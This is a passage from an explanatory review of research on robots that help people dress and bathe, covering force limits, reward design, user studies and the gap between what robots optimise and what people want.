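| The garment presses on the person with more than 1,000 units of force | −0.001 for each unit above 1,000 |
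| The gripper is within 1 cm of the arm | −0.01 |
| The centre of the sleeve's opening is within 3 cm of the arm | 0.02 |
| The centre of the opening is more than 7.5 cm from the arm | −0.05 |

The factor of five encourages the robot to turn at the elbow. It also makes five times as much excess force worthwhile for covering a centimetre of upper arm as for covering a centimetre of forearm, which is unlikely to match anyone's wishes. The robot receives the progress reward at every step, so it gets more reward by reaching the shoulder sooner, whether or not the person is in a hurry.

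Wang and colleagues wanted the penalty to prevent pain, but they set its force limit at the point where simulated cloth began to pass through the simulated arm. The simulator's units do not correspond to newtons, so the limit marks the point where the simulation stops being realistic rather than where a person would want the robot to stop.

### Pulling, freeing the cloth or giving up

The size of the force penalty matters most when a sleeve snags. Take a simpler reward,

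progress − w × force

where progress is in centimetres, force is the strongest pull in newtons and w is the weight on force. Suppose the sleeve has caught at the elbow with 30 cm of arm still to cover. The robot can pull until the sleeve gives way, which takes 40 N. It can back up, free the cloth and continue, which takes only 5 N but uses up time, so it covers 25 cm. Or it can do nothing. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

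| Choice | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull harder | **26** | −10 | −370 |
| Free the cloth | 24.5 | **20** | −25 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Pulling scores highest when w is below about 0.14, because the extra 5 cm is then worth more than the extra 35 N. Doing nothing scores highest when w is above 5. Even careful dressing involves some force, since fabric rubs on skin, and a robot with a heavy enough penalty avoids that force by never dressing anyone. Both results are alignment failures, because a robot with perfect sensing and control would make the same choices.

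No single weight suits everybody. On a stiff arm, freeing the cloth might take 15 N and gain only 10 cm. The robot with a weight of 1 dressed the first person sensibly, but here it would score −5 for freeing the cloth, so it would leave the sleeve at the elbow. Engineers who had tuned the weight on supple arms would have no reason to suspect this problem.

Wang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by not penalizing the robot for gentle force below the limit, but this depends on the limit being right for the person.

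### One policy for arms that keep still

Wang and colleagues trained separate policies for 27 ranges of arm position, then combined them into a single policy that works across all 27 ranges. On a mannequin, the robot got the sleeve most of the way up the upper arm in all 50 trials. It did less well with 17 volunteers aged 19 to 29. Over 425 trials with five garments, the sleeve covered an average of 86% of the arm and 71% of the upper arm, and it reached the marker that counted as success in 57% of trials.

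This robot had no force sensing. It recorded the position of the bare arm before starting and then moved as if the arm stayed there, because the sleeve would soon hide it. Volunteers tried to keep still, but Wang and colleagues suspect that small unconscious movements explain part of the gap between the robot's results on people and on the mannequin. In a brief test with one person, the robot succeeded when the elbow bent inwards by 5 degrees but failed at 10.

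Cloth also caught on real arms more often than on simulated ones. The simulated garments were stretchier, so a robot that pulled too high above the arm could usually still get the sleeve on. With less stretchy fabric, the same movement left the sleeve stuck.

Wang and colleagues note that earlier research with impaired participants had supported the assumption that the arm stays still. But most of their own volunteers, who were all 29 or younger, had sore arms after 30 trials. Someone with weak muscles might find even one trial too long.

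### A limit that progress cannot outweigh

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, kept the camera-based policy but added a filter that rejects forceful movements. The robot now chooses each movement as follows:

1. The vision policy proposes a set of movements, with a few random ones mixed in.
2. A second network predicts the force each would produce, using the camera's view, the last five force readings and the movement itself.
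3. The software discards every movement with a predicted force above 5.4 N.
4. The robot makes the remaining movement that the vision policy rates most highly.

A reward lets the robot use more force if that covers more of the arm, whereas the filter rules out a 10 N pull however much of the arm it would cover. If every proposed movement is over the limit, as happened at about 4% of steps, the robot makes the one with the lowest predicted force.

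Simulators reproduce the forces from cloth poorly, so the researchers trained the second network on 264 real dressing trials with 11 people. They also compared the filter with other designs in simulation, where force is again in the simulator's own units:

| Design | Arm covered | Average force above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 77% | 45.5 |
| Vision policy with a learned correction and a force penalty | 77% | 24.6 |
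| Vision and force in one policy, with a force penalty | 58% | 7.5 |
| Force filter | 74% | 2.7 |

Of the two designs with a force penalty in the reward, one pulled too hard and the other left much of the arm bare. They also differed in how they learned, so the penalty may not fully explain these results.

In tests with ten new volunteers aged 19 to 36, the trade-off between covering the arm and limiting force disappeared. Across 240 trials, the sleeve covered 81% of the arm with the filter and 71% with the two designs that lacked it. The average force above the limit was 0.09 N with the filter and between 0.34 and 0.39 N without it. Sun and colleagues explain that a hard pull on a real arm often meant the cloth had caught, so avoiding hard pulls also kept the sleeve moving.

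The researchers chose 5.4 N by looking at forces in successful, safe trials, and thought it would be comfortable. Volunteers tended to agree, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 for whether the force was appropriate. The researchers acknowledge that the volunteers were younger than most people who would need the robot. They had also asked the volunteers to hold their arms steady.

### Eight thousand guesses about progress

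In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the arm stays still, because many people who need help with dressing cannot hold an arm out for long. In simulation, they first trained a policy that used only the visible part of the arm, but kept the simulated arms still because moving them made the simulator unstable.

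The robot therefore had to learn about movement from real people. In 192 recorded trials, the policy tried to dress eight volunteers aged 21 to 29 while they made various arm movements. To learn from these recordings, the robot needed a reward for each moment, but a laboratory camera cannot measure exactly how far a sleeve has gone, as a simulator can.

Hao and colleagues built the reward from comparisons between pairs of images. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, supplied 4,000 labels by choosing the image that better showed "successfully dressing the jacket onto the arm". Another 4,000 came from a simple rule that the later of two images from the same trial is better. The researchers then fitted a reward to all 8,000 labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, as Tien and colleagues had done for feeding.

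The time rule works when the sleeve keeps moving up the arm. But suppose the sleeve catches on the elbow after 20 seconds and the robot pulls for another 40. The image at 60 seconds shows the sleeve in the same place under more strain, yet the rule ranks it above the image at 20 seconds. Every pair of images from those 40 seconds is mislabelled in the same way, so more such labels would only reinforce the mistake. A reward fitted to them could score taut fabric more highly and so encourage the robot to keep pulling.

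The vision-language model's labels do not rely on an assumption of progress, but they are noisy. The model gives inconsistent answers because two images taken a moment apart may look almost identical, and the sleeve may hide the elbow. It also cannot measure force from a picture, and a sleeve straining against the elbow may look much like one that fits closely. Neither set of labels records whether the person was comfortable.

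Since the two methods go wrong in different situations, combining them is sensible. Hao and colleagues tested this with three people, who made three arm movements each:

| Labels | Arm covered | Upper arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 from each method | 87% | 73% |
| 8,000 from the vision-language model | 84% | 66% |
| 8,000 from the time rule | 77% | 61% |

The order is what one would expect, although nine trials per method are too few to say how large the benefit is.

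### A penalty that stops at eight newtons

The final reward adds a penalty for force, which in simplified form is

0.1 × (F / 8)² for a force F up to 8 N, and 0.1 for anything stronger.

The force penalty is 0.025 for a pull of 4 N and 0.1 for one of 8 N, but it is also 0.1 for one of 18 N. That is the largest possible penalty, and it is a twentieth of the range of the total reward, which the software keeps between −1 and 1. If a stronger pull raises the reward for how well dressed the arm looks by more than 0.1, the total reward increases despite the penalty.

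This resembles the low-weight column in the snagging example, but it may have done less harm than the formula suggests. Only about 5% of the recorded forces exceeded 8 N, and the robot learned from those recordings instead of experimenting on people. The researchers also ended any trial in which the force passed 18 N. They say they took this limit from Sun and colleagues, but that paper gives 15 N.

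The new policy also uses force readings as clues to what the camera cannot detect. These readings change how the network processes the camera's view. For example, if the sleeve hides the elbow and the pull suddenly changes, the robot may be able to infer that the arm has bent.

In a second simulator with moving arms, the new policy covered 64% of the upper arm on average. Vision alone covered 36%, and adding the force filter raised this only to 37%. Hao and colleagues explain that the filter cannot predict force well without information about where the arm will go next. Another likely reason is that the filter can only choose among movements the vision policy proposes, and a policy trained on still arms may never propose following an arm as it rises.

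### Waving, scratching and reaching for a phone

The main study had twelve participants, aged 21 to 39, and 264 trials. Hao and colleagues bought two garments with long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch, which made the test harder than the data collection. Participants copied six arm movements from videos and improvised a seventh. They did all seven in both garments with the new policy, for 168 trials, and some of them with each of the older designs.

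On average, the new policy covered 85% of the arm and 74% of the upper arm. The results for each movement were:

| Movement | Arm covered | Upper arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| Waving | 93% | 87% |
| Using a phone | 92% | 86% |
| Receiving a bottle | 92% | 84% |
| Scratching the head | 86% | 73% |
| Improvising | 86% | 74% |
| Rubbing the nose | 84% | 74% |
| Lowering the arm | 60% | 40% |

In the 48 trials that allowed a direct comparison, participants gave the new policy a median of 6 out of 7 on four questions: whether it had dressed them successfully, used appropriate force, been comfortable and coped with their movements. The older designs got medians of 4 or 5. Seven of the eight differences were statistically significant. The exception was the comparison with vision alone on coping with movement, the problem the new policy was meant to solve. The new policy covered more of the arm than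 vision alone, so participants may have judged how well it coped with movement by something other than how far the sleeve went.

The paper's appendix describes two failures. In one, a participant lowered their arm and the garment caught beneath the elbow. The sleeve covered almost the whole arm, so little of it was visible to the camera. In the other, some participants struggled to lower an arm inside a narrow sleeve and pulled the garment and the gripper down too. The training data probably included few pulls that strong, because the garments used in training had wide or stretchy sleeves.

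In the other failure, a participant scratched their head and the robot turned inwards while the sleeve was still on the forearm. It then moved sideways in front of the person without getting any further up the arm. Hao and colleagues had already removed simulated runs with early turns from the training data. The fivefold reward for the upper arm may have encouraged such turns, though nobody has tested this.

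The robot performed worst when people lowered their arms. This is the most worrying case, because people lower their arms when they get tired. Most volunteers in the data-collection study had tired arms by the end of a session, and a person with muscle weakness might let the arm sink in the first minute.

### What twelve volunteers can show

Hao and colleagues report their participants' sex and age but mention no impairments. They intended the large movements to test how the robot would cope with tremors, spasticity or changes of posture. But a person who waves on request can also stop waving, straighten an elbow when the cloth tightens or ask the researcher to end the trial.

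The movements may also have been unusually slow, because the script for the data-collection sessions asked volunteers to move more slowly than they naturally would, and the main study followed a similar procedure. The robot takes about one step per second, so a spasm could tighten the sleeve and end before the robot responded. Volunteers also moved mostly after the hand was in the sleeve, so the study leaves out people who cannot hold a hand still long enough to begin dressing.

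The 85% is therefore good evidence that the robot can follow deliberate movements by people without disabilities, but it does not show how well the robot would dress someone with spasticity or a stiff elbow. The 18 N limit also needs testing with disabled users. A healthy young person may easily tolerate that force, which is about the weight of 1.8 kilograms, but someone with a painful shoulder may not. The acceptable force may also vary between parts of the body.

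### When the robot asks for help

A robot could also ask the person what to do. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a dressing arm connected to a chatbot that accepts typed messages. When the force passes 35 N, the robot pauses and the chatbot asks whether the person can free the garment. If they can, the arm becomes easy to push so they can move the cloth by hand, and the robot resumes when they confirm the snag is gone. Otherwise, they can abort the task or let the robot back up and try another path. The robot gives up if it is still stuck after 40 seconds.

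The person can also report pain. The robot then pauses and offers to stop or to continue more gently. If the person chooses to continue, the robot moves more slowly, and the person can ask it to slow down further. If the person asks again once the robot has reached its minimum speed, the robot aborts the task and the chatbot tells the person that it will call for help.

To set the force thresholds, Rafiq and colleagues measured an occupational therapist dressing seven healthy people who imitated the stiff arm postures common after a stroke. Their limits are much higher than those of the other studies:

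| Force | Response |
|---|---|
| 5.4 N | Sun and colleagues' filter rejects the movement |
| 8 N | Hao and colleagues' force penalty stops rising |
| 15 N | Sun and colleagues end the trial |
| 15 N | Rafiq and colleagues' robot records a possible snag |
| 18 N | Hao and colleagues end the trial |
| 35 N | Rafiq and colleagues' robot pauses and asks |

The robots, sensors and garments differ, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. Still, a force that ended a trial in one laboratory counted as the top of the normal range in another. None of the three teams reports letting participants choose their own limits.

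Rafiq and colleagues tested the system by deliberately trapping the fabric. In 12 trials with human help, 31 snags became serious, and the person freed 25 of them. The person aborted after the other six, so half of the trials ended without a dressed arm. In nine trials where the robot worked alone, it freed the cloth in 20 of 23 serious snags and ran out of time in the other three. Both methods took about seven seconds on average when they worked. In all three trials with neither method available, the force rose to between 40 and 60 N and the participants had to press the emergency stop.

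These results support pausing, but the robot asks rather late. In the paper's detailed example, the robot recorded a possible snag at 15 N and kept pulling as the force climbed to 35 N over the next 7.6 seconds. Asking at 15 N might have spared the person most of the strain. However, there were 44 possible snags in 12 trials, and a robot that asked about every one would soon become tiresome. It could at least slow down or loosen the cloth instead.

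The robot responds to pain by reducing its speed, even when someone types "too tight" and wants less pressure. Moving slowly may help if the sleeve is dragging on sore skin, but a caught sleeve can hurt just as much when pulled slowly. This mismatch is an alignment failure even though the robot understood the message and carried out its instructions correctly. Of the three pain trials, two ended at the elbow because the person asked for more reductions than the robot could make, and one finished at the shoulder.

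Both participants were healthy members of the research group. They could type with one hand while the robot dressed the other arm, and could use that hand to free the cloth. A person who can do neither would depend on the robot's own recovery, which failed in a third of its trials. They would also need another way to report pain, and Rafiq and colleagues plan to add speech.

### New dressing machines in 2026

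Newer systems respond faster to movement or avoid the usual reward. In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues, a separate team based in Hong Kong, argue that a few measurements and a simple reward cannot fully specify good dressing. Their robot instead learns from expert demonstrations on still arms. During dressing, it tracks the patch of bare arm just ahead of the sleeve and shifts its planned path whenever that patch moves. They designed it to respond more than 50 times a second, far faster than Hao and colleagues' robot.

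In tests with nine people, three types of garment and six arm movements, the system did better than the alternatives on dressing progress, freedom of movement and comfort. Demonstrations can teach a robot where to move a sleeve, but this system has no force sensing, so it may miss a snag under the cloth. The researchers suggest adding force feedback later.

Liu and colleagues' coat-dressing robot has two arms and simulates the fabric as it works to estimate the shape of cloth that the cameras cannot see clearly. It puts one sleeve on the person, helps to position their other arm and then puts on the second sleeve. This is closer to what people mean by being dressed, though a front-opening coat is still easier to put on than a jumper that goes over the head.

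*Self-Wearing Adaptive Garments via Soft Robotic Unfurling* (Kim, Heap and colleagues, 2025), from KAIST in South Korea and Stanford University in the United States, describes a garment with the robot built into it. The garment starts as a fabric tube turned inside out, with narrow inflatable tubes running through channels in the fabric. As air makes the inflatable tubes grow, they push the folded edge forward, and the garment unrolls along the limb. Each part of the fabric settles onto the skin instead of sliding over it, so there is much less friction to cause a snag.

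In demonstrations, the system put on a sleeve in 14 seconds, a jacket in 13 and trousers in 21. It also worked around a test joint bent by 120 degrees, pushing to straighten it about as hard as a 300-gram weight at the fingertips would. The wearer does not have to keep still, because the soft tubes follow the limb.

The paper was one of five chosen for an award from more than 1,700 in its journal, according to KAIST's *VINE Team Wins RA-L Best Paper Award for the Second Year* (2026). In July, Park (2026) reported on the group's work in *South Korea-US team unveils robotic technology that dresses the wearer*. FBC News carried the same story, in which Kim said a full suit took about ten seconds. Kim thought of the idea while cycling in the rain and wishing for a raincoat that would put itself on.

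The design avoids much of the trade-off between force and progress, because the soft tubes press lightly and the fabric hardly drags. But a wearer who changes their mind still needs a way to stop it, and Kim and colleagues propose a better user interface among other improvements. They also want to automate loading the garment, which a carer would otherwise have to do before each use. They have not yet tested the system with people who have mobility impairments or shown that it can take clothes off.

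## Bed bathing and the force each body part will accept

A washing robot presses on bare skin, and a full bath would require it to touch nearly every part of the body. The dressing robots used the same force limits along the whole arm, but a limit that suits a forearm may be too high for a stomach. Whether people accept a touch also depends on its purpose, not only its force.

### One wipe with two explanations

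In *Touched by a robot* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2011), a robot called Cody wiped the forearms of 56 people lying in a hospital bed in a laboratory. *Towards an Assistive Robot that Autonomously Performs Bed Baths for Patient Hygiene* (King, Chen and colleagues, 2010) describes the wiping movement, which their group had developed for bed baths. Participants knew they would meet a robot, but not that it would touch them. Cody lowered a flat, towel-covered hand onto the arm, wiped 14 centimetres in one direction and back, and withdrew. The average force was 2.4 N and hardly varied between people, according to the longer account of the experiment, *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013).

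The groups differed only in what Cody said and when. Cody told half the participants that it was cleaning them and told the other half, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." Within each half, Cody spoke to 14 people before the wipe and to the other 14 afterwards.

Ten of the 28 people in the comforting group agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning group. The comforting group also rated the touch as less necessary, at 2.9 out of 7 compared with 4.8. Both differences were statistically significant. Nobody reported pain, and the force was the same in both groups, so a lower force threshold would not have addressed the objection. This is an alignment failure because Cody did what its programmers intended even though those ten people would have preferred it not to.

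The spoken warning seemed to make the experience worse, although the researchers had expected it to help. People whom Cody warned felt significantly more agitated. They also reported a less positive mood and a stronger wish that the robot had not touched them, but these two results were weaker and could be due to chance, given the number of questions asked. Finger sensors that measured sweating showed that people's arousal rose by about the same amount whether Cody spoke or reached out first. The moving arm therefore probably served as a warning in itself, which may explain why speaking did not help. Three of the people whom Cody warned said that its voice had startled them, and one of them called it "thundering". The result is therefore a better argument against a loud, sudden voice than against warnings in general.

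The participants were aged 18 to 29, most were engineering students, and none needed washing. A patient who did might welcome the cleaning more. Chen and colleagues also excluded six people, about one in ten, who had misunderstood why the robot was touching them, even though the scene was very simple. That was sensible for the experiment, but a hospital cannot exclude such patients. Charles Kemp, who led the laboratory, told Georgia Tech (2011) that making healthcare robots safe and effective would not be enough if people could not tell what the robots intended.

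### An arm across the stomach

Cody touched each person with one hand in one place. A robot washing somebody in bed may have to reach across them, with its forearm resting on their stomach while its sponge wipes their far arm. If it lifts its elbow to take pressure off the stomach, another part of the robot may press harder on the shoulder, or the sponge may come off the skin.

Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, designed a controller for such cases. Sensors along the robot's arm detect where it is touching the person and how hard. The controller then tries to keep two kinds of error low. One is the tracking error, which measures how far the sponge is from where it should be on its path. The other is a force error for each body part the robot is touching:

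force error = the larger of 0 and (force − comfort threshold)

Suppose the comfort threshold for the stomach is 10 N. If the arm presses with 14 N, the force error is 4 N; if it presses with 9 N, the error is zero, and the robot gains nothing by pressing more lightly. When the robot touches one body part in several places, the formula uses only the strongest contact. Two contacts of 9 N on the stomach would count as zero error, although the person would bear 18 N in total.

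### Ranking instead of weighing

The dressing rewards weighed force against progress, but PrioriTouch puts its objectives in a strict order. The robot pursues the top objective as well as it can, then pursues the next using only movements that do not disturb the first, and so on.

A robot arm with seven joints has seven independent ways of moving, and holding a sponge at a fixed position and angle uses six of them. The seventh is a swing of the elbow, like the one a person can make with a palm flat on a table. If tracking comes first, the robot can use only that swing to reduce the force on the person's stomach, which leaves no way to reduce the force on the shoulder. Putting the stomach first lets the robot lift its arm away, but the sponge may drift off the skin.

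A strict order prevents the robot from pressing too hard on the stomach in order to clean the arm better. But it ignores how far each force exceeds its threshold. If the stomach ranks above the shoulder, a stomach force 1 N over its threshold takes precedence over a shoulder force 15 N over. With a weighted sum, the robot would probably reduce the shoulder force first. PrioriTouch addresses this by changing the order as the forces change, so the results depend heavily on how well the robot has learned when to change it.

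### From "my stomach hurts a bit" to a new order

Seven body parts can be put in 5,040 orders, too many to try on anyone. PrioriTouch learns which order to use with a contextual bandit, a program that chooses an action to suit the current situation, observes the reward for that action alone and updates its estimates. Each time, it has to choose between the action that has worked best so far and one it has hardly tried.

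To balance the two, the program scores each option by adding its expected reward to an uncertainty bonus that shrinks with experience. It uses these scores to fill the order one place at a time. Its choice of body part for the top place affects its choice for the next, because the top objective has already used up some of the arm's freedom.

The rewards depend on what the person says. The software matches each remark to a body part and one of four changes in force: a large decrease, a small decrease, a small increase or a large increase. It treats "My stomach hurts a bit" as a small decrease for the abdomen. The robot adjusts the abdomen's comfort threshold, and the program then earns reward for ordering the body parts so that the abdomen gets suitable priority. It loses reward whenever the force on a body part exceeds that part's threshold.

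Eleven volunteers without mobility limitations tried adjusting the robot's force by describing how they felt and by giving the change they wanted in newtons, which is more exact. This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a human operator supplied abilities that the robot lacked. Ten preferred describing how they felt, and they found it significantly less demanding and less irritating.

The four changes cover only the amount of force. A person's stomach may hurt because an edge is digging in, or because the robot's arm has rested there for several minutes. PrioriTouch would treat both complaints as requests for less force, much as the dressing robot responded to "too tight" by slowing down. Pressing less may help, but moving the contact a few centimetres might help more.

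### Practising away from the body

A bandit learns partly by trying options that turn out to be bad, and on a real person each bad option could hurt. PrioriTouch therefore does most of its experimenting in simulation:

1. The robot records the remark, adjusts the threshold and saves the current positions and forces.
2. It retreats to a safe position chosen in advance.
3. It sets up a simulated copy of itself and the person in the saved positions.
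4. It tries different orders on the copy until its learning settles.
5. It returns to the person and continues washing with what it has learned.

The learning took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved. That is quick for a robot, but it may feel slow to someone lying wet and half uncovered.

In the bathing study, the system built its simulated copy of the person from an overhead camera's view, and that copy can be wrong. If the simulated stomach is three centimetres lower than the real one, an order that clears the stomach in simulation may still press on it in the bed. The sensors on the arm would then register the force and the person could complain again, which would start another round. An inaccurate copy is likely to mean more discomfort and waiting for the person before the robot gets it right.

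Madan and colleagues tested this by making the shapes in the copy fit less well. With a 75% fit, the robot needed 12% more remarks than with an exact one. This is reassuring about shape, but the test did not cover other errors in the copy. If the person shifts during the pause, the saved position is out of date. The rewards in the copy also depend on the robot's estimates of the person's comfort thresholds. If the robot wrongly believes that the shoulder can take 20 N, an order that puts 18 N on it will look fine in simulation. Only the real person can correct that error, and someone who has lost feeling in the shoulder may not be able to.

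### Comfort thresholds from a drawing

The robot needs starting thresholds before it has heard any remarks. Madan and colleagues based them on a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, of whom 49 reported a disability. Participants saw a sketch of a soft, inflated, roughly human-shaped home robot. They then marked which of 37 body regions they would be comfortable having it touch for practical help, in emergencies and to show sympathy.

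Participants chose arms and hands most often, and the upper and lower back when they imagined needing firm support. Few chose the buttocks or genitals. The researchers left out fingers and toes, reasoning that assistance usually involves larger areas.

They combined these choices with published measurements of the force at which each body part begins to hurt:

comfort threshold = 0.7 × pain limit × (times people chose this part ÷ times they chose the most popular part)

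For example, if a body part begins to hurt at 40 N and people chose it half as often as the most popular part, its threshold is 0.7 × 40 × 0.5, or 14 N.

This is a cautious place to start, but the formula treats reluctance to be touched as if it were physical tenderness. People probably avoided choosing the buttocks because they are private. The resulting force threshold is very low, which could leave the robot unable to clean skin that is not especially delicate. A lighter touch also won't satisfy someone who does not want a robot to touch them there at all. A bed bath has to include private areas, so a robot would need to ask whether it may wash them, or leave them to a carer. The formula also gives each body part a single threshold, even though Chen and colleagues found that the same force may be welcome for one purpose and unwelcome for another.

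### Spheres, cylinders and coffee grounds

The first tests used simulated spheres pressing against a stationary robot arm. Each sphere represented a body part with its own force threshold. With two spheres, PrioriTouch did about as well as a simpler bandit algorithm that ignored how the objectives affect one another. With three or four, PrioriTouch needed less feedback to rank the objectives correctly.

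In a simulated bed bath, the arm touched seven body regions while it wiped a limb. The researchers ran four wiping paths with three simulated users and compared PrioriTouch with two simpler methods. One ranked body parts in a fixed order taken from the survey, and the other gave top priority to whichever body part was furthest over its force threshold. PrioriTouch exceeded the thresholds significantly less often than either. The fixed order sometimes finished the wash faster, but less comfortably. An older planning method exceeded the thresholds about three times as often as PrioriTouch. In all these tests, a program generated the complaints from thresholds the researchers had set, so the results show that the robot can learn preferences of this form, but not that real preferences take this form.

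The researchers then had a real arm reach a goal through a maze of upright cylinders, each representing a body part. When the arm pressed too hard on a cylinder, it retreated, practised on the copy and tried again. It eventually reached the goal.

Finally, eight people without visible mobility limitations lay down while the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. They pretended to have limited movement, kept still during contact and said when something was uncomfortable. The baseline was the method that puts the largest excess first.

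| Average rating out of 5 | Largest excess first | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Seven of the eight participants said they would prefer PrioriTouch for care. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The ratings suggest that comfort may not have been the reason for the preference. Both methods scored so highly for comfort and safety that there was little room for improvement, and the largest gap was in how well the robot cleaned. One participant said that both methods got stuck at first but that PrioriTouch "did pretty well on the second attempt".

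Somebody had to steer the robot's arm along a suitable path beforehand, and PrioriTouch then adjusted the contact as the arm repeated it.

### Stated and felt comfort

Madan and colleagues do not expect the survey to be right about any particular person, for two reasons. First, what people say in advance can differ from how comfortable they are once a robot touches them, because comfort also depends on the direction of the force, the approach, the speed and the length of contact. It also changes with posture, clothing and tiredness. Second, the survey participants had imagined a soft, inflated robot, whereas the bathing study used a jointed arm covered in sensors.

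The Cody experiment offers a possible example of this gap. Eleven of the 28 people who had no warning said afterwards that they would have liked one, but the people who were warned responded less favourably to the touch. The two groups contained different people, and those who wanted a warning presumably did not imagine it in a thundering voice. Still, a designer who relied only on these requests would have added a feature that made people's response to the touch worse.

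Comfort can also change from one touch to the next. All 56 participants let Cody wipe them a second time in the same way, and their average score for positive mood fell from 27.6 to 22.9 on a scale from 10 to 50. Boredom may explain much of this, since the session took about 45 minutes, with long waits and many questionnaires. The drop is still a reason not to assume that one good rating will last.

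Learning from remarks during the wash is sensible, as long as the robot does not treat every earlier statement as a rough guess. It can revise a prediction such as "I think I could stand firm pressure on my back" if experience shows it was wrong, but it should respect a refusal such as "Do not touch my chest" even if the touch causes no pain. None of PrioriTouch's four changes can express a refusal. If a patient dislikes a touch but says nothing, perhaps out of embarrassment, the program can learn only from the forces.

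### Washing, rinsing and drying a forearm

*RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier robot from the same Cornell laboratory. The robot handles force more simply but comes closer to giving a bath, because it washes a forearm with soap, rinses it and dries it.

The robot first has to tell which skin is dry, soapy or wet. Soap is easy to see, but a thin film of water on skin is not, so the robot uses a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one. Room-temperature water shows up as a cool patch on warm skin. To train the software, the researchers painted a nursing mannequin's arm in six skin tones, heated it to body temperature and photographed it with and without hair, soap and water. They also photographed real arms.

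The robot washes with long, firm strokes and pats the skin dry, as human carers are advised to do, because rubbing can tear fragile skin. Its sponge is mounted on springs that let it tilt and give way as it passes over the arm. The springs provide some protection even when the force readings are wrong.

Before the wash, RABBIT demonstrates the movement at a standard force, and the researchers adjust the force if the person finds it uncomfortable. The robot then uses that force for the whole wash. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this will not suit people whose preferences change partway through, and that the robot cannot adapt to tremors.

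Eleven people without mobility limitations and one with multiple sclerosis tried it. On average, they rated the full wash 4.83 out of 5 for comfort and 4.33 for performance. Just over half had been neutral or uneasy beforehand about a robot touching them, and all of these people said afterwards that they had felt comfortable. A single adjustment therefore seems to be enough for most people when the robot washes one easily reached forearm.

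The participant with multiple sclerosis was 45 and had lived with the condition for 26 years. Their arm naturally turned palm down, a position the researchers had not prepared for, but the robot managed all three tasks. This participant's worst discomfort came from soap and water left underneath the arm, where the camera could not see and the sponge could not reach. This was a capability failure that force measurements would not have detected. The participant also wanted the robot to clean between the fingers and toes, areas the later survey left out.

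### Henry Evans shaves himself

Before Henry Evans ate yoghurt with the help of the PR2, he had used the robot to look after his face. *Robots for Humanity* (Chen, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2013) describes how the project began. A stroke had paralysed Evans, but he had regained enough movement in his head and one finger to use a computer. In 2010 he saw Kemp demonstrate a PR2 on television and imagined using it as a substitute for his own body. He contacted the researchers, and he and his wife Jane, his main caregiver, helped to design the tools. By July 2011 he could scratch an itch and shave his cheek with the robot in a laboratory, according to Georgia Tech's *‘Robots for Humanity’ Helps Man with Quadriplegia Perform Daily Tasks* (2011).

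Evans decided where the shaver went, so the robot did not have to guess what he wanted. Hawkins, King and colleagues report in *Informing Assistive Robots with Models of Contact Forces from Able-bodied Face Wiping* that he still nicked and grazed his skin in his first test of the shaving system. The recordings showed that he had been pressing the shaver against his face with about 25 N.

A man holding his own razor feels the pressure in his hand and his face and can ease off at once, but Evans felt it only in his face and had to correct it through a computer. The researchers therefore programmed the arm to back away when the force exceeded 10 N. In the next test, Evans triggered this a few times, learned to stay mostly below the limit, and shaved his cheek and chin without a nick.

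The 10 N came from a pilot study of able-bodied people shaving. In the main study, nine students wiped talcum powder off their faces with an instrumented tool, and the four men among them also shaved. The researchers estimated the force each person was aiming for in every stroke:

| Task | Median force | Highest force |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the cheek | 2.4 N | 5.5 N |
| Wiping the chin | 2.0 N | 5.4 N |
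| Wiping the nose | 1.9 N | 7.8 N |
| Shaving | 1.9 N | 8.2 N |

The table leaves out one man who pressed much harder than everyone else when wiping. A robot with limits based on the other eight people might have kept backing away from him. Forces varied far more between people than within any one person's strokes, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest letting users set the force themselves.

Evans went on to shave himself in his own home. The robot's part, as Hawkins, Grice and colleagues (2014), in *Assistive mobile manipulation for self-care tasks around the head*, describe it, was mainly to hold the tool at places that he chose around his head. This is a form of variable autonomy, because he made the decisions about his face and the robot handled the joints of its arm. The three approaches to force compare as follows:

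| | RABBIT | PrioriTouch | Evans and the PR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot touches | One forearm | Several body parts at once | The face |
| Who chooses where the tool goes | The robot | An operator, in advance | Evans, as he goes |
| How the person affects the force | One adjustment before the wash | Remarks during the wash | By steering, up to 10 N |

Steering suits a task such as shaving, where the user has strong preferences about where the tool goes and only one part of the robot touches them. Steering is also slow, and it would be much harder during a bed bath, when the user would have to guide the sponge while keeping the rest of the arm off their stomach and shoulder. In a later study by the same laboratory, people with severe motor impairments steered a PR2 remotely, and 80% managed to pick up a water bottle and bring it to a mannequin's mouth. The engineer Phillip Grice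 told Medical Xpress (2019) that the robot's capabilities were still limited compared with those of able-bodied people.

A bathing robot that adjusted its own contact with his body would spare Evans most of that steering, but PrioriTouch learns from spoken remarks and he cannot speak. He would have to report a sore stomach through a computer while the arm was still pressing on it. Researchers have kept working with him on faster controls. In August 2023, two students spent a week at his home testing a head-worn device for steering a robot, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS Researchers Learn Much From In-Home Test of Adaptive Robot Interface*.

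## Language models between the user's words and the robot

The bathing robot PrioriTouch reduced every remark to one of four changes in force. But people may also want a robot that feeds or washes them to stop talking, wait longer or avoid blocking the television. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce suitable replies, can match a much wider range of requests to what a robot can do. The user says or types a request, the model turns it into robot settings or a series of steps, and ordinary software carries them out.

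Suppose somebody says "not so much ketchup". The wish can get lost at any of these stages:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text and may get a word wrong.
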